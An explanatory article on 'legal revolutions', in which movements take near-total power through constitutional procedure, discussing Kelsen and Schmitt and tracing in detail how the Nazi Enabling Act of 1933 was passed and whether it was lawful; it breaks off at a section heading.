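# Legal revolutions: taking near-total power through elections and constitutional procedure

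## What is a legal revolution?

In a legal revolution, a movement changes the regime through, or under cover of, the procedures of the constitution it replaces. The movement wins office by election or lawful appointment, then uses the powers of the state, including the power to change the law, to remove the limits on its own rule. The standard example is Germany in 1933, where Adolf Hitler was lawfully appointed chancellor and parliament passed an Enabling Act that let his cabinet make laws without parliament. The best-known recent cases are Venezuela, after Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and Hungary, after Viktor Orbán's party won the 2010 election.

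German lawyers already used the phrase "legal revolution" in 1933. Mehring, in *Die „Ehre Preußens“ in der „legalen Revolution“*, a study of the constitutional lawyer Carl Schmitt in the spring of that year, reports that they applied it, with some ambiguity, to the whole change of system. One of them, Heinrich Triepel, promoted it in a newspaper article on 2 April. According to Mehring, they all knew that the legality was questionable in many respects. Because the definition uses the words "under cover of", a takeover can count as a legal revolution even if one of its steps broke the law.

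In a legal revolution, each order has a statute behind it, so an official who refuses to obey looks like the lawbreaker. A coup d'état, by contrast, openly breaks the law. Soldiers or officials seize powers that no rule gives them, as the Chilean armed forces did in 1973. In a self-coup, an elected leader does much the same from inside the government, suspending the constitution under which he won office. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, closed Congress with the army's help in April 1992 and ruled by decree. On the day of a coup or self-coup, judges, officers and civil servants can see that an order has no legal basis and have to decide whether to obey it. In a legal revolution, that moment may never come. Fleck, in *Backsliding Democracy and the Slippery Slope of Conceptual Weakness*, identifies "excessive legalism" as the mark of the newer autocracies, which usually grow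 out of a slow deterioration and keep the old institutions while emptying them of substance.

A legal revolution differs from an ordinary landslide in how the winners treat the conditions under which they could lose. The size of the victory is a poor guide. In July 2024 the British Labour Party won 63 percent of the seats in the House of Commons with about 34 percent of the vote, a wider gap than Orbán's party had in 2010. Nobody calls that a legal revolution. A British government with such a majority can pass almost any law and still lose the next election badly.

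The process has three stages. First the movement wins office. Then it removes checks by taking control of, or abolishing, the bodies that can stop a government, such as constitutional courts, second chambers, independent prosecutors and regional governments. Finally it makes its own defeat unlikely by rewriting electoral law, dominating the media, or giving loyal officials terms long enough to outlast a lost election. The stages overlap in practice. A captured court helps remove checks when it lets a doubtful statute stand, and helps keep the movement in office when it rules on a disputed vote count. A movement may also stop partway. If it has removed the checks but still faces a fair election, it is dangerous, but voters can still remove it.

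### Kelsen and the chain of authority

The phrase "legal revolution" is hard to reconcile with the best-known legal definition of a revolution, which comes from the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. He began by asking what makes it lawful for the state to imprison a man. A court sentenced him under a criminal statute, the legislature passed the statute, and the constitution authorised the legislature. An earlier constitution may have provided for the present one. Kelsen's *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) follows this chain back to a historically first constitution, whose authority lawyers can only presuppose. He called that presupposition the basic norm.

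Legal continuity lasts as long as every change follows the rules in force when it is made. A revolution breaks that continuity because a new order replaces the old one, in Kelsen's words, "in a way which the former had not itself anticipated". The definition does not depend on violence or on whether the revolutionaries are a crowd in the street or the ministers themselves. Kelsen's later text *The Dynamic Aspect of Law* states the test more precisely as whether the constitution changed in a way that the constitution valid until then did not prescribe.

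By that test, "legal revolution" is nearly a contradiction, because a change that follows the amendment rules to the letter is an amendment, however drastic, and only a change that breaks them is a revolution, which makes it illegal. In Kelsen's theory, a law's validity also doesn't depend on its content. "Legal norms may have any kind of content," he wrote, so a properly enacted amendment abolishing elections is as valid as one that moves the capital. The phrase makes sense only if "revolution" describes the political change and "legal" describes the procedure.

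Two other parts of the theory help explain why a movement would bother to follow legal procedure. First, most of the old statutes remain in force after a revolution, with the same wording. Kelsen holds that they are new law because their authority now comes from the new order, but a shopkeeper or a traffic judge would notice no change. Second, lawyers treat the new order as valid if people generally obey it, whereas if the attempt fails, the same acts are treason under the old order. Defects in the procedure therefore matter most while officials can still refuse to cooperate. Once a movement has looked lawful for long enough to secure obedience, it no longer needs to be lawful under the old constitution.

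In *The Permanent Legal World Revolution*, an essay sympathetic to Schmitt, Jokubaitis argues that the Nazis brutally exposed the shortcomings of Kelsen's theory. The criticism has some force as a complaint about politics, because a lawyer who relies only on Kelsen's test has no grounds to object to a constitution that abolishes itself by its own rules. It is weaker as a criticism of the definition, since Kelsen was describing what lawyers treat as valid law and kept that separate from the question of what deserves obedience.

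### Schmitt and the equal chance

Schmitt, Kelsen's great opponent, began by asking why the minority defeated in an election should obey. He answered this in *Legality and Legitimacy*, a short book he finished in July 1932, six months before Hitler became chancellor.

In a parliamentary state, the law is whatever the majority enacts by the correct procedure. *Kirchheimer and Schmitt on "Legality" and "Legitimacy"* (Adair-Toteff, 2022) summarises the argument that when 51 people out of 100 command and 49 obey, the numbers alone give the 49 no reason to obey. Older political thought would have allowed them to resist a tyrant, but democratic theory dropped that right on the ground that the people now rule themselves. Their remaining reason to obey is the prospect of winning next time. A procedure that is neutral between the parties can therefore bind the losers only if every party keeps an equal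 chance of becoming the majority.

Whichever party governs gains three advantages, which Schmitt called political premiums on the lawful possession of power. The government interprets vague terms such as "public order" and "emergency". Its acts are presumed legal in doubtful cases. Its orders take effect at once, even if a court may later find them unlawful.

Suppose a party with 51 of 100 seats passes a law that lets the interior minister ban meetings that threaten public order. The minister bans the opposition's rallies in the last month of a campaign. The opposition sues, but the court doesn't hear the case until after the election. The law passes Kelsen's test because it was made by the correct procedure, yet the minority has lost some of its chance to become the majority. Schmitt thought that such advantages are small in quiet times, when anyone can roughly calculate who will win. In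 a crisis, he thought, they can be decisive, because the interpretation of vague terms such as "public order" then determines who may speak, assemble or stand for office. A party that gained power legally can then deny its rivals the same legal route, which Schmitt compared to closing a door behind itself.

Schmitt saw no neutral way to prevent this. The equal chance depends on trust, since no party has reason to offer it to a rival that will refuse to return it. Somebody would have to decide which parties are disloyal, and whoever governs would hold that power as one of the premiums. A constitution that admits every party may admit one that will deny the equal chance to the others, but allowing exclusions lets the government use them against its competitors.

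In a 1933 reply written with Nathan Leites, Otto Kirchheimer, Schmitt's former doctoral student, rejected Schmitt's claim that majority rule is tolerable only among a homogeneous people. As Adair-Toteff reports, he pointed out that many democracies had coped with crises, including Germany between 1925 and 1929. He added that under the authoritarian government Schmitt preferred, the majority would have to submit along with the minority, and he asked who would guard the guardians. In a 1932 essay, Kirchheimer had also traced the damage to institutions other than parliament. The president and the civil service were ruling by emergency decree, and officials and courts were treating the Communists as enemies of the state while tolerating the Nazis. This unequal treatment looks like good evidence for Schmitt's premiums, but it also seems to count against his politics, since it came from the authorities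 he wanted to strengthen.

Schmitt went on to serve the Nazi regime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* observes that his declared defence of the democratic Weimar constitution of 1919 is at times hard to distinguish from a call for a more authoritarian one. Mehring dates his change of sides to the days after the Enabling Act. He joined the Nazi party with effect from 1 May 1933, worked on the law that placed Reich governors over the German states, and became a Prussian state councillor in July. As late as 1950 he told a former associate that Hitler's power had been fully legal and even democratically legitimate. His account of how a governing party can close off political competition does not depend on his character, and one can accept it without accepting his remedy, a strong president standing above the parties. That remedy failed, since President Paul von Hindenburg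 himself appointed Hitler.

A legal revolution passes, or seems to pass, Kelsen's test of whether the new order's authority can be traced back through the old constitution. It fails Schmitt's test of whether opponents still have an equal chance to win power at the next election.

### Autocratic legalism, abusive constitutionalism, competitive authoritarianism

Recent scholars have mostly dropped the old phrase in favour of narrower ones. Kim Lane Scheppele, an American sociologist of law, writes of autocratic legalism, in which elected leaders use their mandate and a programme of legal reform to dismantle the checks on them. Her main contribution is a distinction between legalism and constitutionalism, which Antal (2025) sets out in *Concepts and Dangers of Authoritarian Law and Politics*. Legalism requires only that a law be made according to the rules for making laws, while constitutionalism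 also requires that it respect the principles of a liberal order, such as individual rights and the separation of powers. The autocrat follows the rules for making laws but uses those laws to undermine liberal principles. On Scheppele's account, the constitutional court is typically the first target because it can strike down a properly enacted law for its content.

She also points out that democracies legitimately differ in their institutions, and that some combinations of legitimate institutions are harmful. New Zealand has a single legislative chamber, Britain elects its lower house in a way that favours the largest party, and politicians in Germany's two federal chambers choose the constitutional judges. A leader who adopts all three can answer each criticism by naming a respectable country that does the same, though none combines them.

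David Landau, a constitutional lawyer, introduced the term "abusive constitutionalism" in 2013 for the use of constitutional change, by amendment or replacement, to make a state significantly less democratic. Antal quotes his view that such change is "a core part of modern authoritarian projects". The concept is narrower than Scheppele's autocratic legalism. An ordinary statute that forces senior judges into early retirement is a clear example of autocratic legalism but, strictly speaking, not of abusive constitutionalism, because it does not change the constitution. Scheppele's concept depends on a leader's ambitions and methods, so it applies even to a leader who tries and fails, but critics will always dispute what a leader intended. Landau's depends on the effect of a public, dated act, which is easier to check but may appear late.

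A legal revolution may end in a full dictatorship or in a regime that can still lose an election. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way introduced the term "competitive authoritarianism" in 2002 for regimes in which elections are real and the opposition sometimes wins them, but the government abuses the state's money, media, courts and police so heavily that the contest is unfair. The term applies regardless of how the regime came about. Fujimori's Peru, one of their examples, became competitive authoritarian through a self-coup. The Nazi takeover of Germany used legal forms, but by mid-July 1933 the Nazi party was the only lawful party, so no electoral competition remained. The third stage of a legal revolution aims to make electoral defeat unlikely rather than impossible.

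### Supermajorities, seat bonuses and constituent assemblies

Most constitutions can be amended only by a supermajority, a required share of votes above one half and usually two-thirds. In a chamber of 300 members, all voting, an ordinary bill needs 151 votes and a constitutional amendment needs 200. This protection depends on no single camp holding 200 seats, so that the government has to win over some of its opponents to change the basic rules.

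A seat bonus, the amount by which a party's share of seats exceeds its share of votes, can make that assumption false. It usually comes from electing one member per district. If a party takes 40 percent in every district against two rivals with 30 percent each, it wins all the seats. How much a bonus matters depends on which threshold it crosses. Labour's bonus in 2024 was about 29 points. In Hungary in 2010, a bonus of only 15 points gave Orbán's party, Fidesz, 68 percent of the seats with 53 percent of the vote, just past the two-thirds of a single chamber needed to rewrite the constitution.

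A movement that lacks a legislative supermajority may try a constituent assembly, a body elected to write a new constitution. Rafael Correa became president of Ecuador in January 2007 with no party of his own in Congress. He called a referendum on creating an assembly with full powers and won. His supporters then took a majority of its seats, and in November 2007 the assembly sent Congress into recess and assumed the power to legislate. The next year, 64 percent of voters approved its constitution. Under Kelsen's definition, replacing a constitution this way is a revolution unless the old constitution provided for it. Defenders of these assemblies reply that the people made the constitution and need nobody's permission to make another. A court that owes its authority to the old constitution can reject that argument only by opposing a vote that has just taken place.

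## How did the Nazi party obtain dictatorial powers in 1933?

Hitler described his plan in September 1930, when he testified at the trial of three army officers from the Ulm garrison who had worked for the Nazi cause in the army. He told the court that his party would come to power legally and then give Germany an entirely different constitution. An armed putsch in Munich had failed in 1923, and elections now looked more promising because the party had just won 107 seats in the Reichstag, the lower house of parliament. Norbert Lammert, then president of the Bundestag, recalled the statement in the parliament's booklet of anniversary speeches, *Vor 75 Jahren* (2008), and added that Hitler had said the same openly both before and after the trial.

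The Nazis had already tried out the enabling act, their main instrument for gaining dictatorial powers, in the state of Thuringia. Wilhelm Frick, a Nazi who became the state's interior minister in January 1930, got one through its parliament that March (Morsey, 2010, *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*). In August 1932 Joseph Goebbels, the party's propaganda chief, wrote in his diary that Hitler meant to demand such an act from the Reichstag and send the deputies home if they refused. He also wrote that once the Nazis were in office, they would leave it only as corpses.

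### Rule by decree, 1930 to 1932

By 1933 the Reichstag had lost much of its role. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president take emergency measures when public order was in danger, and suspend certain basic rights. The Reichstag could demand the repeal of a decree, but the president could respond by dissolving the Reichstag. In March 1930 the last government with a parliamentary majority broke up over unemployment insurance. President Hindenburg then appointed chancellors who governed mainly through his decrees, starting with Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party. When the Reichstag voted down one of these decrees that July, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version of the decree. The Reichstag met only twice after the election of July 1932, and three times after the November election.

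Enabling acts were familiar too. Morsey counts six of them between 1919 and 1923, along with 136 emergency decrees, and argues that they had accustomed the public to parliament standing aside. The Nazis took the words "distress of people and Reich" in the title of their own act from an enabling act of December 1923. Moderate parties had granted special powers before, though never on the scale that Hitler requested in 1933.

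A decree under Article 48 also removed an obstacle outside parliament, the government of Prussia. Prussia held about three-fifths of the German population and had the country's largest police force, and Social Democrats led its caretaker government. On 20 July 1932 the conservative chancellor Franz von Papen obtained the decree, which deposed this government and made him Reich commissioner for Prussia. The ministers went to court instead of resisting, and the ruling in October left the Reich in practical control of the police. Papen had not done this for Hitler's benefit, but when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Prussian police were available to his government.

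### A cabinet with three Nazis

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. The cabinet contained only two other Nazis: Frick, as Reich interior minister, and Hermann Göring, who had no Reich ministry but took charge of Prussia's interior ministry and police. Most of the rest were conservatives who expected to control Hitler. University of Oregon lecture notes suggest that appearing constrained helped him. Defenders of the republic could hardly rise against a chancellor whom the president had lawfully appointed.

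The cabinet minutes in Morsey's collection show how little the conservatives wanted to preserve parliament. At the first meeting Alfred Hugenberg, leader of the German National People's Party (DNVP) and minister for economics and agriculture, proposed suppressing the Communists to obtain a majority. Hitler objected that one could not ban the six million people behind the party, and that a general strike would damage the economy more than an election would. The next day he reported that the Centre Party would not agree to adjourn the Reichstag for a year, so new elections were unavoidable. Papen, now vice-chancellor, said that the coming election should be the last and that Germany should never return to the parliamentary system. Hitler then made this a binding promise, and made another that the result would not change the composition of the cabinet.

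The second promise was meant to reassure his partners. Together, the two promises meant that Germans would vote once more on a government that had already decided to stay in office whatever the result. Ernst Oberfohren, the DNVP's leader in the Reichstag, said publicly on 17 February that after winning a majority the coalition would pass an enabling act and send the Reichstag home for a year or two.

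### The Reichstag Fire Decree and the election of 5 March

On 27 February the Reichstag building burned, and the police arrested a Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, at the scene. Historians still dispute whether he acted alone, and the Oregon notes conclude that the best evidence points to him as the arsonist. The government called the fire the start of a Communist uprising, and on 28 February Hindenburg signed a decree "for the protection of people and state" under Article 48.

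The first of the decree's two main parts suspended seven articles of the constitution until further notice. These articles protected personal liberty, the home, private correspondence, free expression including the press, assembly, association and property. The police could now hold a person without charge. The second part let the Reich government temporarily take over the powers of any state government that failed to restore public order. Since the Reich government judged whether a state had failed, it could use this clause against any state it did not control.

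The government used both parts of the decree at once. According to the Oregon notes, the authorities and the SA, the party's paramilitary force, rounded up about 10,000 opponents within 48 hours, nearly all of them Communists and Social Democrats. In the first half of March the government put commissioners in charge of the states it did not yet control, usually after SA intimidation and an ultimatum. Bavaria was the last to give in. Morsey calls the decree the real constitution of the Third Reich because it created a permanent state of emergency, and thinks the Enabling Act would not have been possible without it. By the time of the vote on the Act on 23 March, opposition parties had already lost their newspapers, their meetings and many of their leaders, which complicates dating the dictatorship from that vote.

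The Nazis won 43.9 percent of the vote in the 5 March election, on a turnout of 88.8 percent. They needed Hugenberg's party for a majority.

| Party | Share of vote, 5 March (percent) | Seats | On 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi party (NSDAP) | 43.9 | 288 | yes |
| German National People's Party (DNVP) | 8.0 | 53 | yes |
| Centre Party | 11.2 | 73 | yes |
| Bavarian People's Party | 2.7 | 19 | yes |
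| Four small parties | 3.3 | 13 | yes |
| Social Democrats | 18.3 | 120 | 94 no, 26 absent |
| Communists | 12.3 | 81 | excluded |
| Total | 99.7 | 647 | 444 to 94 |

The coalition had 341 seats, 17 more than it needed to pass ordinary laws, so it could have governed by the normal procedure. Otto Wels, the Social Democratic leader, pointed this out in the debate on the Enabling Act and said that the government therefore had a duty to govern constitutionally.

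### What the Enabling Act said

German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)* gives the law's five short articles in English. Article 1 let the cabinet enact national laws, in addition to the usual procedure, including laws on the budget and public borrowing, the two matters over which parliaments have traditionally held most power. Article 2 allowed the cabinet's laws to depart from the constitution as long as they did not affect the institutions of the Reichstag and the Reichsrat, the chamber where the state governments sat. The president's powers were to remain unchanged.

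Under Article 3, the chancellor signed and published these laws, and they took effect the following day. The constitution's rules on legislation did not apply to them. Article 4 let the government make treaties without parliament's consent. Under Article 5, the Act would expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced the present one.

The Enabling Act's protections were weaker than they appeared. Article 2 preserved the Reichstag as an institution, but this condition could be met even if the Reichstag never sat or contained only Nazis. The article did not protect basic rights, the courts, the states or the other parties. The president formally kept his powers, but he could no longer use one of the most important, because Article 3 allowed laws enacted by the cabinet to take effect without his signature.

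On 15 March the conservative minister Hugenberg asked in cabinet whether the president would take part in making laws under the Enabling Act. Otto Meissner, who ran Hindenburg's office, replied that this was unnecessary and that the president would not ask for it. According to a letter written the next day, Papen and the justice minister, Franz Gürtner, both thought the president's involvement indispensable, but the final text left it out. The finance minister, Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, later recalled that he and a colleague had also tried to restrict the subjects the Act would cover. By his account, Hitler first agreed, then reported that the party leaders had asked for no restriction and said that the cabinet need not be stricter than they were. Krosigk's account of his own resistance may be self-serving, but the minutes lend it some support. They show that on 20 March Hitler told the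 cabinet that the Centre's negotiators had asked only for a small committee to keep them informed.

### The two-thirds rules

Because the Act changed the constitution, two-thirds of the Reichstag's 647 members had to be present, and two-thirds of those present had to vote yes. The coalition had 341 of the 432 deputies required for attendance, so it needed members of other parties both to attend and to vote yes.

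On 15 March, Frick explained how to reduce the number of members who had to attend. If the government did not count the 81 Communist seats, the house would have 566 members and only 378 would have to be present. He had already joked in public that the Communists would miss the opening because they had more urgent work to do in concentration camps. Göring added that the government could have some Social Democrats thrown out of the chamber if necessary.

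A boycott was still a danger, because attendance would fall below even the lower figure if the Social Democrats and the Centre both stayed away. The coalition therefore proposed changing the Reichstag's rules to let its president, Göring, suspend members who missed a sitting without leave, and to count members liable to suspension as present. In committee the Social Democrat Paul Löbe objected that the purpose was to make obstruction useless, and the Nazi who reported to the house agreed. The Centre's representative backed the change, arguing that others would decide elsewhere whether it altered the constitution. The Reichstag adopted it at the start of the session on 23 March, so the Centre gave up its best means of blocking the Act a few hours before voting on it.

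Deputies cast 538 votes, 444 for and 94 against. Göring first announced 441 in favour, and the official record corrected this. He also used the total of 566 members, but this did not affect the attendance test, because the 444 deputies who voted yes alone exceeded the 432 required.

The Bundestag booklet notes that the Act would have had its majority even if the Communists had been able to vote. That is correct, but it takes the Centre's votes for granted. Morsey puts the Centre's deputies at 72, one fewer than its seats. If they had voted no and everyone else had voted as they did, the result would have depended on who was in the room:

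| Deputies voting | Yes votes needed | Result with the Centre in favour | Result with the Centre against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 538, as on 23 March | 359 | 444, passes | 372, passes |
| 564, with the 26 missing Social Democrats | 376 | 444, passes | 372, fails |
| 645, with the Communists as well | 430 | 444, passes | 372, fails |

The arrests had therefore weakened the Centre's power to block the Act. Had every deputy been present, the Centre could have defeated it alone. With so many absent, it also needed the 19 deputies of the Bavarian People's Party to vote no, which would have cut the yes vote to 353, too few to pass the Act. They might well have done so, since the two Catholic parties were close, and nobody could be sure beforehand how many Social Democrats would attend. Hitler wanted the Centre's agreement in any case, telling the cabinet that it would raise the government's prestige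 abroad.

### The bargain and the vote

Ludwig Kaas, the Catholic priest who chaired the Centre Party, met Hitler with two colleagues on 20 and 22 March. They asked for the president's continued involvement, a committee to discuss each law in advance, and the exclusion of certain subjects. Hitler agreed orally to most of this. He promised to do nothing against the president's will and said that the states, the judges, church schools and officials who belonged to the Centre were safe. He also said that if the Enabling Act failed, he would carry out the measures anyway on the grounds of a state emergency.

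The Centre Party put its demands in writing, and Hitler worked many of them into his speech to the Reichstag on the afternoon of 23 March. Morsey prints the two texts side by side, and they differ on several points. When the Centre asked him to deny any plan to interfere with the independence of judges, Hitler said that judges could not be removed, but that in return their judgments must be elastic enough to preserve society. The Centre wanted equality before the law for everyone who supported the state, but he offered it to those who did not withhold their support from the government. He did not mention the promised committee, and instead reserved the right to inform the Reichstag of his measures "from time to time". The Centre's deputies also expected a letter confirming the promises, and were still waiting for it the day after the vote.

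The Reichstag met in the Kroll Opera House, with a huge swastika behind the platform. The Oregon notes quote a Bavarian Social Democrat who described young men at the entrance shouting for the Act and insulting the deputies. The police arrested the Social Democratic deputy Julius Leber as he tried to enter. Inside, men of the SA and the SS, the party's elite guard, lined the walls behind the Social Democrats. Hitler ended his speech by telling the members to decide for themselves between peace and war.

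Wels was the only speaker to oppose the law. He told Hitler that freedom and life could be taken from the Social Democrats, but not their honour. Hitler replied with a long attack, saying that he did not want their votes and that he was asking the Reichstag for something he could have taken anyway. Kaas then announced the Centre's consent, on the assumption that Hitler's assurances would guide the new legislation. The Bavarian People's Party and the small parties also consented. The evening sitting, including all three readings of the bill, lasted a little over an hour and a half. The Reichsrat, where the new commissioners now controlled many of the states' votes, met the same evening and raised no objection.

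### Why did the Centre Party vote yes?

Fear helps explain why the Centre voted for the Enabling Act, but it is probably not the full explanation. Göring had proposed on 7 March to tell the party that all its officials would lose their posts if it refused. On the morning of the vote, Kaas warned his deputies of unpleasant consequences for the party and said the government would get its way by other means if the majority failed. But the Social Democrats were in far greater danger, and all 94 voted no. When some of them suggested sending a written statement and staying away, the objections came mainly from the women in the group, and Louise Schröder said she would go even if the Nazis tore her to pieces.

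This comparison weakens the argument from fear but does not refute it. The Social Democrats had already suffered the persecution Hitler was threatening others with, and could hope for little from a yes vote. The Centre still had civil servants, schools and associations to protect, and threats work best on people who believe they can save something by giving way.

A second common explanation is that the deputies mistakenly believed the promises made to them. Kaas told his party that the president, the courts, the states and the churches would keep their position, and Morsey concludes from the internal discussions that these promises impressed the deputies. The historian Heinrich August Winkler, whom Lammert cites, attributes the middle-class parties' consent to blackmail, deception and self-deception.

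Several deputies, though, understood the law very well. Brüning told the meeting that it was the most monstrous demand ever made of a parliament, and that nothing guaranteed that Hitler would keep his promises. Eugen Bolz of the Centre wrote to his wife that whatever they did would be disastrous. A Bavarian deputy compared the vote to signing one's own death warrant. Theodor Heuss, who voted yes for the small State Party and later became president of West Germany, wrote that he had known even then he could never erase that vote from the story of his life. Lammert says that most party representatives failed to see the law's full consequences, while Morsey says that the deputies knew the significance of their vote. Both may be right, since the deputies could have recognised that they were ending parliamentary government without foreseeing what would replace it.

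Even if nobody believed the promises, Kaas needed them to justify the party's decision to its voters. On 22 March he asked Hitler in what form the assurances could be made public, so that those voters would understand it.

A third explanation is that the Centre partly shared Hitler's aims. It was hostile to communism, and its leaders had lost confidence in parliamentary government. In his speech, Kaas called for putting national unity above party. On 20 March he had advised against demanding the release of all the imprisoned Social Democrats, in case some turned out to have been involved in Communist plans. Shared aims easily explain the DNVP's votes, but are a weaker explanation for the votes of Centre politicians who called the bill monstrous in private and tried for three days to soften it.

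The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff finds all three explanations incomplete or misleading. In *Ruling Oneself Out*, Ermakoff (2008) compares the German vote with the one at Vichy on 10 July 1940, when the French parliament gave Marshal Philippe Pétain full powers, including the power to write a new constitution. He explains the votes by collective alignment, in which each deputy's decision depends on what he expects his colleagues to do. A deputy who opposes such a law alone takes a great risk and achieves nothing, but if a hundred others join him, the risk is smaller and they may succeed. His colleagues are just as uncertain as he is, so they all watch who moves first, sound out the people they trust, and read public statements for signs of where the group is heading.

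Suppose that each of 70 deputies will vote no if he expects at least 30 others to do the same. All 70 will vote no if they expect 40 others to, and none will if they expect only 10, even though their opinions of the law are the same in both cases. The outcome then depends on small signals, which may include a leader's silence.

Much in the Centre's records fits this account. Kaas declined to recommend a decision. In a trial vote after Hitler's speech, 57 deputies voted in favour, 9 voted against and 5 abstained. The minority then agreed to follow the majority for the sake of the party's future, and every Centre deputy who took part in the public vote voted yes. The pattern extended beyond the party, since each group that might have objected had another group's acquiescence as a reason not to. Kaas told his deputies that the president had accepted the Act and that no help would come from the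 conservatives in the cabinet. Hitler told those conservatives that the party leaders had asked for no restrictions.

The theory explains why deputies voted together better than it explains why they voted yes. The Social Democrats also hesitated and consulted one another, then voted no together. In the Centre's trial vote, 57 of the 71 who took part were already in favour. Fear of what would follow a refusal and hope of protecting Catholic institutions probably explain most of that majority. Alignment explains why the 14 doubters joined them, and perhaps how some of the 57 had made up their minds earlier in the week.

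The French case supports Ermakoff's argument because the circumstances were so different. France had just lost a war, Pétain led no mass party, and no election had given him a mandate. Still, the deputies and senators approved the act by 569 votes to 80. *Political Dynasties in Defense of Democracy*, by Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck, examines the vote using the legislators' biographies. An earlier version of the study, *A Positive Effect of Political Dynasties*, reports that members of families whose political founder had defended democratic ideals were at least 7.6 percentage points more likely to oppose the act. Such a family tradition may have given a legislator a reason to vote no that did not depend on what his colleagues would do. The finding is a correlation among people who differed in many other ways, and most legislators had no such tradition.

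### From the Act to August 1934

Hitler had told the Reichstag that he could have taken the powers without its vote. This was at least partly true, since he had the police, the SA and the Fire Decree behind him. But the vote made his power look legal. Goebbels wrote the next day that the Nazis were now masters of the Reich under the constitution as well. Winkler argues that the appearance of legality secured the loyalty of most Germans and, most importantly, of the civil servants. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act* reports that the Supreme Court accepted the majority and overlooked the missing deputies. Whether the Act met the requirements of the constitution remains in dispute.

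The trade unions and the remaining parties were gone within four months. On 2 May the Nazis stormed trade union offices nationwide. The government banned the Social Democratic Party on 22 June. The other parties dissolved themselves under pressure. The DNVP, whose votes had given Hitler his majority in March, did so on 27 June, and the Centre followed on 5 July. On 14 July the cabinet used its new powers to declare the Nazi party the only party in Germany and to make it a crime to maintain or found another.

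The cabinet then dismantled institutions that the Enabling Act had promised to leave intact. In February 1934 it abolished the Reichsrat by law. On 1 August, as Hindenburg lay dying, it passed another law that would merge the presidency with the chancellorship upon his death. When he died the next day, Hitler became head of state and commander of the armed forces, and nobody had the authority to dismiss him any longer. Voters approved the change in a plebiscite on 19 August with about 90 percent of valid votes, but no legal opposition remained to campaign against it.

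The Reichstag survived as an assembly of Nazis that met occasionally to hear Hitler speak. It extended the Enabling Act in 1937 and 1939. Hitler extended the act by decree in 1943, and the Allies repealed it in September 1945.

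## Was the Enabling Act lawful?

Article 76 of the Weimar constitution let parliament amend the constitution by passing a law, subject to the two-thirds rules for the Reichstag and a two-thirds vote in the Reichsrat. Both chambers approved the Enabling Act on 23 March 1933, and Hindenburg signed it the next day. Anyone who denies that it was lawful has to show either that Article 76 did not permit a law with this content or that one of the chambers did not validly pass it. The lawyer Hans Schneider (1953) examined both points in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*. He judged the Act by the law as most German lawyers understood it in 1933, not by what they later learned from the dictatorship.

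### The precedents

The government could point to many earlier enabling acts. *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (2014), by the German parliament's research service, lists eleven between 1914 and 1927, a broader count than Morsey's. The Reichstag passed the first unanimously at the start of the First World War. In October 1923, during the hyperinflation, a Social Democratic interior minister, Wilhelm Sollmann, introduced one, and only 24 deputies voted against it. Eight voted against another that December. Lawmaking by the executive had also become routine by the time Hitler took office. In 1932, by Schneider's count, the Reichstag passed five laws while the president issued 60 emergency decrees.

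Frick's first proposal, on 15 March, followed the act of December 1923 almost word for word. The draft the cabinet approved five days later went much further. Under the acts of 1923, ministers could issue ordinances with the force of law. The 1933 Act made the cabinet a second legislature, able to pass full statutes that overrode the constitution. The historian Karl Dietrich Bracher, whose verdict Morsey reprints, adds that the earlier acts were emergency measures meant to preserve the constitution. The precedents therefore show that parliament could delegate some of its power, but are weak evidence that it could delegate nearly all of it.

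### Did the power to amend have limits?

Carl Schmitt made the best legal argument against a law like the Enabling Act five years before the Reichstag passed it. In his *Verfassungslehre* (1928), as Schneider reports, he held that parliament could use Article 76 to replace particular provisions only if the identity and continuity of the constitution as a whole survived. Parliament could not use it to abolish the federal system, for example, or even a single state.

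Gerhard Anschütz, the leading commentator on the Weimar constitution, dismissed Schmitt's limits on amendment as a suggestion for some future constitution. He found no support for them in the wording of Article 76 or its drafting history. In his view, the required majorities could change anything, including the republic, democracy and parliamentary government. Richard Thoma, another prominent constitutional lawyer, called the limits wishful thinking presented as law, and wrote that neither enthusiasm for the republic nor fear for it could alter what Article 76 allowed.

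Most lawyers sided with Anschütz and Thoma, so Schneider concludes that the content of the Act was lawful by the standards of the time. Gotthard Jasper, another historian in Morsey's collection, writes that under Weimar law parliament could have set up even a fascist dictatorship if it followed the correct procedure, but he thinks it did not follow that procedure when it passed the Act.

Anschütz did not sympathise with the Nazis. The pro-Nazi jurist Otto Koellreutter wrote in 1933 that Anschütz had always sharply rejected the thinking behind the new state. His position had a practical merit, because whoever enforces unwritten limits on amendment decides which parts of the constitution no majority may touch. But it left the republic with no legal defence against a two-thirds majority in its own parliament. Article 79 of West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 is close to Schmitt's earlier view and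 puts certain principles beyond the reach of any amendment.

By then Schmitt had long since stopped defending his 1928 doctrine that there are limits to how far a constitution can be amended. In a law journal in 1933 he welcomed the Act as a turning point in constitutional history and argued that the cabinet could now make constitutional law. He did not try to show that the Act stayed within his limits, and it is hard to see how he could have. He relied instead on a 1920 judgment in which the Reichsgericht, Germany's supreme court, had held that a state's authority does not depend on a lawful origin. If judges had accepted the revolution of November 1918 on that ground, he argued, they had all the more reason to accept a national one. Strictly speaking, he did not contradict himself, because a limit on amendments does not apply to a revolution. But the doctrine then fails to protect a constitution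 against revolution, which is when it would need protection.

Paul Hartmann, writing from Prague the same year, saw a problem in Schmitt's article, because giving a revolution a legal basis in the old constitution means denying that it was a revolution. Nazi lawyers never quite resolved this. According to the legal magazine JUSTICE, Schmitt's student Ernst Rudolf Huber declared in 1939 that the Weimar constitution had ceased to exist when Hitler was appointed chancellor. Yet he named the Enabling Act as a foundation of the new order, although it had become law only through Article 76 of that constitution.

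### The missing deputies

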